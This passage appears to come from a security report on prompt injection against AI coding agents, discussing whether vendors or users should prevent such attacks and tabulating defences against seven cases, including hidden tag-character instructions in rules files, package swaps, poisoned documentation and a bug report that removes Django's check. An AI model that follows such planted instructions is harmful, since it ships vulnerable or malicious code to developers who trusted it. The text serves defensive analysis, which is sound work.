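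GPT-4o's result also shows that detection depends heavily on the type of file. An instruction to send private data elsewhere is out of place in a README, but a rule about which package to import is normal in a rules file. This may be why PromptArmor, which also relies on a language model's judgement, did so much worse on Wang and colleagues' files.

### Who should prevent these attacks

Companies have often responded to reports of these attacks by pointing to a decision the user made. Cursor and GitHub did this with the Rules File Backdoor, and Anthropic and Microsoft did it with attacks from project folders that the user had chosen to trust. OpenAI planned no changes after NVIDIA's report.

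This position is defensible because a vendor can't know which packages a customer's employer has approved, and an agent that questioned every project rule would be tiresome to use. Kao and colleagues accept that restricting an agent's trust in documentation would make it worse at its main job.

Making users responsible for catching prompt injection assumes that they can make an informed decision, which is impossible with invisible text and often unrealistic with a large patch. Vendors also choose which files an agent loads automatically and how clearly it reports them. Sourcegraph and Amazon fixed hidden-text attacks on their agents, so not all vendors treat the problem as the user's responsibility.

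It makes more sense to give each job to whoever can do it. Vendors are best placed to remove tag characters before the model receives them, show which instruction files are active, and stop an agent that has recognised an attack. Employers are better placed to approve packages and decide who may edit AGENTS.md. On this view, the vendors' position is reasonable when a visible rule names a package, but weak when the text is invisible. Maloyan and Namiot suggest liability rules and rewards for reporting flaws, to give companies a financial reason to invest in security.

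### Defences against the seven cases

In the table below, "measured" means someone tested the defence on that attack or a close variant, even if the test was small. "Inferred" means the entry follows from how the attack and the defence work.

| Attack | Before the model | In the model or agent | After the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment added to completion requests (INSEC) | CodeSentinel detects most of the comments, with an F1 of 0.90 (measured) | Ranking by source is unlikely to help, because the comment arrives inside the developer's code (inferred) | CodeQL catches many of the weaknesses, but the study used it to define success (measured) |
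| Renamed variable (XOXO) | CodeSentinel has an F1 of 0.80 (measured) | A request to avoid vulnerabilities reduces the related NameTrap attack only from 22.3% to 19.2% (measured) | A security test written for the weakness catches it, but the study used such tests to define success (measured) |
| Poisoned documentation and examples | Instruction filters miss flawed examples that contain no instructions (inferred) | Relevant security advice reduces success from 93% to 71% or from 80% to 40%, depending on the model (measured) | Static analysis catches some common mistakes (inferred) |
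| Malicious bug report | A safety filter passed the report that removed Django's check (measured, one case) | Ranking by source is unlikely to help, because the user asked the agent to act on the report (inferred) | Bandit flags 10.4% to 13.2% of SWEADV's successful attacks, and ordinary tests barely help (measured) |
| Invisible instructions in a rules file | Removing tag characters removes text written in them (inferred) | Claude Code consistently refused hidden text in a skill in February 2026 (measured, informal test) | A reviewer may notice the unexpected script (inferred) |
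| Package swap in a rules file | Five detectors miss 20% to 100% of malicious files (measured) | Claude Code refuses on suspicion in 16 of 87 tasks (measured) | An enforced list of approved packages blocks the import from working (inferred) |
| Instruction file planted by a library or website | An integrity check can flag the new file (inferred) | A trust prompt helps only if the user hasn't already trusted the folder (inferred) | Reading the diff reveals NVIDIA's five-minute delay, but a subtler flaw could get through (inferred) |
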